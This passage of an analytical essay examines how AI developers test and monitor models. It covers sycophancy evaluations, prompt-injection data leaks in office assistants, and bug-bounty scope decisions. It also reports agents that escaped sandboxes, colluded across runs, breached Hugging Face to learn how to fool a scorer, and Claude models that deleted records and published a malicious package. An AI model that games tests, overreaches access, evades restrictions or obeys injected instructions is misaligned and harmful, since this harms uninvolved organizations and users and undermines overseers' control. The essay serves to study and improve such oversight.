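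OpenAI added that "our evals won't catch everything", and that real-world use helps it find subtle or emerging problems. This is true but a weak defense of the April release, because the company's own testers had sensed a problem without the public's help. OpenAI had a somewhat better case on emotional reliance, since it said far fewer people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. But in 2020 its researchers had already seen users become dependent on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

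The first published results appeared in August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so a good result on a similar test is weaker evidence than it looks. The live figures are more convincing because real users wrote the prompts, though OpenAI still decided what counted as sycophantic.

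OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August without a finished test for emotional dependency, a risk it described as important but hard to measure. Two months later, it ran new tests on the August model and an updated one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores don't measure how often the model failed in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had again released a model before it could test for a risk it knew about. Both tests were part of its standard safety review before deployment by the time of GPT-5.1 in November.

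The incentives were still there in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

By 2026 OpenAI was testing long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that complied with policy:

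| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

OpenAI also made these conversations difficult on purpose, so the scores are not failure rates for typical users. Progress wasn't steady, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its self-harm score was the lowest in the table. So a test can be part of the release process without a worse score blocking the release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements over Sol in all three areas. It also listed emotional reliance among the risks for which OpenAI applies stricter rules to users under 18.

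OpenAI has also found a way to look for some real-world problems before release, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes past conversations, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then estimate how often the new model misbehaves, and an automated auditor looks for new kinds of misbehavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Among behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. Its worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

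This method might well have exposed the flattery in the April update. It can't reliably measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, but the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days. The auditor would still have had to treat enthusiastic praise as a failure, which OpenAI's release tests didn't do. The method also replaces only one answer at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up as a user and a model encourage each other.

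Outsiders can't run the same test because the conversations are private. When OpenAI ran it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. The WildChat estimates are still useful, and an outside auditor could choose which behaviors to look for.

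## Data exfiltration from AI assistants and the vendor's definition of a vulnerability

Outsiders can test an AI assistant for data leaks with just an account and some made-up secrets, without seeing anyone's private conversations. Security researchers have reported many such leaks since 2023. The vendor decides whether each report describes a vulnerability, so its threat model affects how it handles failures that other people have found, as well as what its own testers look for.

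### How an assistant leaks data

In CSET's example, an office assistant sends out company data because it follows instructions hidden in an email. Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks such an assistant an ordinary question. The material it gathers to answer may include a stranger's malicious email as well as private records.

No permission check has to fail for the records to leak. The receptionist may read the records, the assistant works with the receptionist's permissions, and the clinic wants it to send messages. The trust boundary fails inside the model. An ordinary mail program displays an email without obeying it, but a language model receives the question, the records and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell whose words have authority. (Models under test have also taken credentials and data without a stranger's instructions, which is a different failure.)

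Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make the theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one prevents the theft. But an office assistant that can't read private files or outside email isn't much use, so vendors usually try to block the way out. Blocking it completely is hard because even loading a picture from a website can send data to whoever runs the site.

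Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of malicious instructions, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.95^k

which passes 50% at 14 attempts. With a filter that caught 99%, an attacker would need 69. Real attempts aren't independent, but that doesn't necessarily help the defender, since an attacker can reword a message that failed.

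### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and files it had retrieved for the user.

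Microsoft already knew about prompt injection. It had a filter for malicious instructions, removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and restricted where the Copilot page could load images from. Only employees could open Copilot, but Aim's researchers started from the fact that a stranger can email an employee and Copilot will read the email. They also assumed that a malicious email could look like an ordinary note to its recipient, which makes it hard for a filter to recognize. They called the result an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

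So EchoLeak was a listed failure in the broad sense. Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points. Aim spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot to find a way through. In terms of P(caught), the outsiders may have contributed more to detection (d) than to scope (s). But "prompt injection" is such a broad entry that a team can list it and still overlook a particular route.

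The severity rating also depended on where the scorer drew a security boundary. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record, shows that the two agreed on how easy the attack was and how badly it could harm confidentiality. But Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary and that an attacker could alter some data, while NIST judged neither to be true.

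The score starts from one number for how easy the attack is and another for its impact. If the damage crosses the boundary, the formula calculates the impact differently and multiplies the sum by 1.08:

- NIST: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

In this case the vendor rated the flaw 1.8 points higher than NIST did. Changing only NIST's answer about the boundary would raise NIST's score to 8.6, which accounts for 1.1 of those points.

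Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished by June 11. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side", and that the fix took this long partly because Microsoft needed time to bring in the right teams and explain this kind of flaw to them. So a company can list a type of flaw as a vulnerability without having anyone ready to fix it.

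Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers and that they needed to do nothing. Its advisory reported no attacks in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft runs the service and, according to Gruss, the attack hid its source from the user. Aim knew of no victims either, but thought most organizations using Copilot had probably been at risk. Aim's own accounts differ on whether those organizations could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack, but Aim's *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside email.

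Similar leaks continued after the fix. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a newer Microsoft agent could leak files through messages it sent without approval. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes another Copilot leak, which Microsoft patched in August.

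### Reports that vendors first turned away

Microsoft accepted Aim's report, but other vendors have at first rejected similar ones. The security firm PromptArmor found a leak in Slack AI, which answers questions about a workplace's messages. Someone with an account could post text in a public channel that made the assistant reveal data from private channels to them if a colleague clicked a link. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the firm reported the leak to Slack on August 14, 2024. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that any member can search and read public channels, which is "intended behavior".

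Slack was right about who may read a public message, but the leak PromptArmor reported depended on whether a public message could control what the assistant did with a private one. Willison (2024) took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor was more forgiving, and noted that Slack's security team had responded promptly and that the whole industry was still learning about this kind of flaw.

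PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the flaw as a way for a malicious workspace member to phish colleagues "under very limited and specific circumstances", and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. Earlier private discussion had ended in a refusal, so publicity probably made a difference.

Anthropic reversed itself more explicitly. By October 2025, it had allowed Claude's code-running tool to contact a short list of approved websites. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the list included Anthropic's file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's data to the attacker's account. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed his report to its bug-reporting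 program within an hour, classifying the problem as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Rehberger considered it a security vulnerability because it involved an adversary rather than an accident. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup".

Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Yet for five days, this failure was outside the scope of the program meant to collect reports of it.

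Bringing the report into scope (s) didn't get the flaw fixed, so the remaining problem was action (a). In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, an assistant for everyday office work, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the flaw Rehberger had reported also worked there. The attack succeeded against Claude Haiku and, in a separate test, against Opus 4.5, a model known to better resist injections. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reports that Anthropic at first stressed users' responsibility for monitoring the assistant, then confirmed plans to change the virtual machine Cowork runs in.

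A month later Anthropic turned down a report from the browser security firm LayerX, in nearly the terms this subject uses. The report concerned Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Claude use other software on a person's computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asks Claude to check a calendar and take care of what it finds, after which Claude follows an instruction in a calendar event and runs an attacker's code. The flaw allows more than a data leak, since such code could read files, steal passwords or change the system. LayerX gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

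Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" and, as of February, had decided not to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It argued that users choose which extensions to install and what to permit, and that the attack works only if they have let the tools run without asking first. That is a reasonable argument about the tool, but someone who lets Claude run commands has not necessarily agreed to run commands from whoever wrote a calendar event. LayerX researcher Roy Paz proposed a "shared responsibility" model that would state who secures which layer.

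In each of these cases, the vendor trusted something that looked safe but that an outsider could influence or use.

| Product | What the vendor trusted | What outsiders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Public messages, which any member may read | They could affect how the assistant handled private ones |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An interface that only employees can open | Strangers' emails reach the model anyway |
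| Claude's code-running tool | Anthropic's own servers | Attackers can have accounts there |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | The user's permission to run a tool | Someone else's text could decide what the tool did |
| Copilot Cowork | Messages from the agent to its own user | Opening one could send data to an outside website |

A threat model that lists only "prompt injection" would cover all five but would not direct a tester to any entry in the last column.

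### Bug-bounty rules as a threat model

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and its rules specify which flaws count. Google's dedicated AI bounty program, announced in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000, excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks (ways of talking a model into breaking its rules) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's earlier rules (2023) had excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also deny rewards for issues the company already knows about.

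In the clinic example, the owner chose the scope and the testers then searched within it. With a bounty, the researcher may find the failure first and learn afterwards that it was out of scope. The product s × d × a is the same in either order, so closing a valid report unread has much the same effect as leaving the flaw out of a test plan.

Four reports from 2025 and 2026 show that vendors decide separately whether to pay for a report and whether to fix the flaw it describes. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) covers the first. The second and fourth come from Willison's collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, and CyberScoop covers the third, a report by the firm Pillar Security.

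| Report | Vendor's view | Bounty | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, October 2025 | Social engineering, so the user's responsibility | Not reported | Declined |
| Google's coding tool Antigravity, November 2025 | Known issue | Not eligible | In progress |
| Antigravity, January 2026 | Valid vulnerability | Paid | After 53 days |
| Claude's web-reading tool, July 2026 | Already found internally | Not paid | Made |

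Google paid for the January report even though the attack could arrive by prompt injection, which suggests that Google excludes the injection itself but not everything an attacker might achieve with one. "Social engineering" is an odd label for the Gemini flaw because the term normally means tricking a person, and this attack hid its instructions in emails or calendar invitations, where the model could read them but the user might never see them.

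Rules like these also influence what people look for, because an exclusion can discourage a search that the vendor never prohibited. Suppose, hypothetically, that searching for a leak takes $3,000 worth of a researcher's time and has a 30% chance of success, and the reward is $20,000. If the vendor accepts 90% of valid reports, the researcher earns an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × $20,000 = $5,400 per search. If it accepts 20%, the average falls to $1,200, which is less than the time is worth, and a researcher who needs the money will look for something else.

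Some companies look for flaws to get publicity rather than bounties. Aim, PromptArmor and LayerX sell security products or services, and finding a well-publicized flaw is good advertising. This gives them a reason to look where bounties don't pay, but they probably also favor leaks that make a dramatic demonstration. Slow or dull failures could be missing from both the vendor's list and theirs.

### Vendors' reasons for excluding reports

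One argument for exclusions is that they reduce the number of reports a vendor has to handle. An attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a vendor that paid for every version could keep paying for the same weakness. Refusing to pay for known issues avoids this, but researchers usually can't see which issues the vendor already knows about. Ayush Paul, who found the July 2026 leak in Claude, couldn't check beforehand whether Anthropic had already found it.

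Another argument is that users are responsible for what they connect to an assistant. When the security firm Zenity reported a leak in the coding tool Cursor in 2025, Cursor's developer called it a known issue and advised users to connect only to services that handle trusted content. Willison points out that this is difficult because attackers can get text into so many places, including a customer's support ticket. The argument is stronger for a programmer who deliberately installs a tool that runs commands than for an office worker using Cowork. Anthropic told Cowork's users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", which Willison considered unfair to people who don't program. Anthropic also advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, while promoting it as a way to organize their desktops.

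Finally, nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers have precise instructions for preventing SQL injection, but no equivalent exists for language models. This gives vendors a good reason not to promise that injections will never work, but a weaker reason to reject a report about a particular leak, because they can often block the route by which the data leaves. In 2025 Willison listed more than a dozen products with such leaks, and the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. The email company Superhuman treated a similar report in January 2026 as a high priority and fixed the leak.

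A vendor's refusal to fix a weakness isn't always final. Zenity said that vendors had patched the weaknesses it found in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio but marked the rest "won't fix". SecurityWeek later updated its article to quote a statement that new, layered defenses "fix this type of issue".

### Standard reports, legal protection and coordination

Longpre and colleagues make three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that would reduce each vendor's control over which reports count. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run broad disclosure programs and promise legal protection (a safe harbor) to researchers who act in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers.

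Much of the first proposal already exists in ordinary software security. EchoLeak's public record has a shared identifier, a standard set of severity questions and room for more than one organization's answers, so readers can see where Microsoft and NIST disagree. The public knows about the private exchanges that followed the Slack and Claude reports mainly because the researchers published them. A standard format might have helped Slack see which boundary PromptArmor meant, but it couldn't have forced Slack to agree that the boundary mattered.

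A program that accepted both safety and security flaws would have helped Rehberger more directly, because a reviewer couldn't close a report by moving it from one category to the other.

The benefit of legal protection is harder to judge. None of the researchers in these cases reported a legal threat, but people who avoid this research for fear of one don't publish anything. Aim spent three months on reverse engineering, the kind of work that Longpre and Appel warned a company's terms may forbid. A vendor's promise not to sue would reduce that risk, but it would not bind other companies whose services the research involves.

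Coordination could warn vendors sooner about flaws that affect their products. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish its repairs before publishing, so other vendors with similar designs learned the details about five months after Microsoft did. The benefit is clearer with Antigravity, which Google built on code licensed from Windsurf, another coding tool. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes how Rehberger reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found in November that they had carried over into Google's product. A shared system might have delivered the reports to Google before the release. It would also have told more people about unfixed flaws, so its operators would have to limit who saw what.

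Vendors have since adopted parts of this, mostly one company at a time. Anthropic confirmed that its program covers data exfiltration. Google created its AI program, although the exclusions conflict with the broad scope that Longpre and colleagues want. After researchers began reporting flaws in Antigravity, Google also published a list of known issues, which at least lets researchers check before spending weeks on a flaw that won't earn a reward. In the 2026 cases, PromptArmor, LayerX and Pillar Security still published their findings themselves, and each vendor decided how to respond. Coordination between companies would not have prevented the Cowork leak, because Anthropic already had Rehberger's report when it released the product.

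## The breach of Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. No person had told them to, whereas in the leaks from office assistants, a stranger supplied the malicious instructions. OpenAI published a detailed account the next month that shows a good deal about what it had and hadn't expected to go wrong.

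### From the test to the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a program with a known flaw. The model must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and on a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it left out its production classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous hacking, to estimate the models' maximum ability.

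Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service that supplied the sandboxes with software. They also used that service as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

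Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data and source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

OpenAI first said the models had broken in to get the test answers, but METR found that they went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

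Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

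### The threat model behind the test

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI describes ExploitGym as a way to measure what a model can do, so that the company can design suitable safeguards before release. This implies a threat model in which a malicious customer uses the model to help carry out a cyberattack. Switching off the filters makes sense for testing the worst case of that threat. But the score only measures whether a model can attack a system when asked, so it doesn't show whether the model will attack one that nobody mentioned.

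OpenAI says the sandbox's controls were meant to address unauthorized outbound network traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into a model's network actions. So its threat model for the sandbox included the AI model itself, at least as a source of unwanted traffic. The report gives no sign that OpenAI had planned for agents that would attack the sandbox's supporting services for days, cooperate across separate test runs, or break into another company.

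OpenAI doesn't reproduce any threat model written before the test, so the assumptions below are inferred from the setup and the company's later changes.

| Apparent assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A sandbox with no direct internet access is isolated | The software service could reach the internet, and agents got out through it |
| Agents in separate runs work separately | They divided up the work and passed on stolen credentials |
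| An agent with an impossible task will fail harmlessly | Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they reasoned for longer |
| A sandbox can stand in for production safeguards | In later tests, ChatGPT's normal setup could cut attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 |
| Existing monitoring covers the riskiest work | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations |

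The gap in monitoring is the hardest of these to excuse because OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. According to AI News, the monitoring had shown that OpenAI's models could be too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. OpenAI was monitoring for roughly the right behavior, but not in the tests where it had removed other safeguards.

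The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized". OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from the incident.

### What each company detected

OpenAI had warnings well before Hugging Face did.

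| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| June 27 | A security tool flags network scanning, and on-call staff let the test continue | |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the software service, and shut it down | |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service | |
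| July 13 | | Cuts off the intruder's access |
| July 16 | | Discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected | |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's network | |
| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used a language model to sort through security data, and that several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. The company saw an automated attacker working through many short-lived sandboxes. The Decoder reports that the attacker took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

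Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were behind the breach. It considered two explanations, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an openly available model with no restrictions. In both, a person was misusing an AI system. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and did not raise the possibility, in its public account, that a developer had lost control of a test.

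Safeguards designed to stop malicious users also hindered the victim's investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model.

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It knew whose agents they were but not that they had left. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights the oddest result, that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was itself a victim.

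In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This is true only in a limited sense, because the alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day by comparing credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken longer to find out. However, Hugging Face had its own lead, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

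### Whether the failure was on the list

Cheating on tests was a known failure. A decade earlier, OpenAI had written about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes more than 100 solutions that its reviewers judged to be cheating. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the UK AI Security Institute had documented the same behavior in leading models.

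Anthropic's Mythos model had already escaped a sandbox during safety testing and emailed a researcher, according to Kahn and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*.

On July 20, the day it traced the breach to its models, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model trained for long tasks. Employees using the model had seen failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed, and OpenAI had paused access to it. In one case described by IT Brief UK, OpenAI told the model to report its results only in Slack, but the model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions and posted the results on a public website. Kahn and Forlini identify this as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI didn't confirm this in its August accounts.

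So anyone listing possible failures could have known that models cheat and that they get around sandboxes. The missing item seems to have been the combination, in which a model attacks an uninvolved company in order to cheat. A team that thinks of cheating as a source of inflated scores will check the scores, but it has less reason to ask what damage the model might do to raise them.

The sandbox was listed and tested. OpenAI says it had validated the sandbox, and the flaws the agents used were unknown at the time, which is a fair defense of the engineers who built it. But those checks evidently didn't reproduce what hundreds of persistent agents could do by sharing discoveries for days, so this part of the failure seems to have come from testing under unrepresentative conditions.

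The defense is much weaker after May. On June 27, two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. After the July 5 shutdown, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its staff had already seen most of the contributing factors by July 8.

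OpenAI says it responded slowly because the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating. It adds that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If so, the gap in the threat model reduced both scope and action, which the formula P(caught) = s × d × a treats as separate factors along with detection. A failure that nobody has listed is harder to act on because the people who see it don't recognize it. For example, on-call staff who find a port scan during a hacking test can easily take it for part of the test.

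### An outside investigation with limits set by OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. The three spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

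OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators answered that it had, mainly because of its impossible tasks.

The agreement left out the first message boards in May, the attack on OpenAI's network after July 13, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. Most of the evidence that OpenAI missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. The investigation still corrected the public account of the agents' motive, so outsiders with good access can learn a lot even when the owner sets the scope. METR also admits that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read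 the transcripts, and that it can't rule out that the model misled it.

Other outsiders found part of the broader pattern. In early September, a group of researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, with more than 15,000 edits dating back to mid-May. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used the forum as a message board for tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had known about the activity for weeks. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled cases the company had already shared.

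According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established process that leads to disclosure. It treated the wiki takeover as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions, and neither OpenAI nor the industry had a standard for reporting that. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set one.

### OpenAI's new scope and the later cases

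OpenAI's reforms widened what it monitors and tests. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. OpenAI also said it would run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, on models it uses only internally. Testing internal models matters because the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that would never have reached a release test.

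Other changes address the slow response. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and has built a test of whether a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It plans audits to look for kinds of misbehavior that its existing tests would miss, though its own staff will presumably still decide what counts as misbehavior. (Anthropic responded to the breach by reviewing its own evaluations.)

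In late July, OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. It had found a small number of lesser cases, in which models used exposed credentials to access accounts on other services. Four of these accounts were accessed in the Hugging Face incident, and a few in other evaluations.

After the wiki takeover became public, OpenAI said it was still notifying others its models had affected in less significant ways, SiliconANGLE reported. The wiki edits and the first message boards date from May, so the July breach looks like the worst known result of a problem that had existed for about two months.

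The breach also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI accepted what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research", whereas in April 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

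## Unauthorized actions by Claude during testing and internal use

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them, and neither had the two organizations it first managed to reach.

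### Hacking tests with an open internet connection

The tests, like OpenAI's, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside firm that tests models' hacking ability for several AI developers, built them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its models without the filters that block hacking in its products.

The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew the connection was open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. So when a model reached a real company's server, its prompt implied that the server was simulated and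 did not forbid accessing it.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

| Model | Circumstances | What the model did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Assumed that the machine belonged to the exercise |
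| Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Broke into the company's web application, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them | Wrote that the internet was simulated |
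| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognized a real company |

OpenAI had the same problem at the same partner. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models, which had also been told it had no internet access, had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Irregular had reported this to OpenAI on July 29. Two developers had therefore relied on one firm's containment, and the second developer's involvement did not expose the open connection.

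This part of the failure was listed but untested, in the terms used for the clinic. Everyone involved meant the exercises to be cut off from the internet, so they evidently knew a connection would be hazardous. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

### A search that had to be widened

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search found the first three incidents, which took place over six runs.

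In August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, the outside group it had asked to investigate, Anthropic found a set that its own July search had missed. The models in these runs also had internet access, and one run contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

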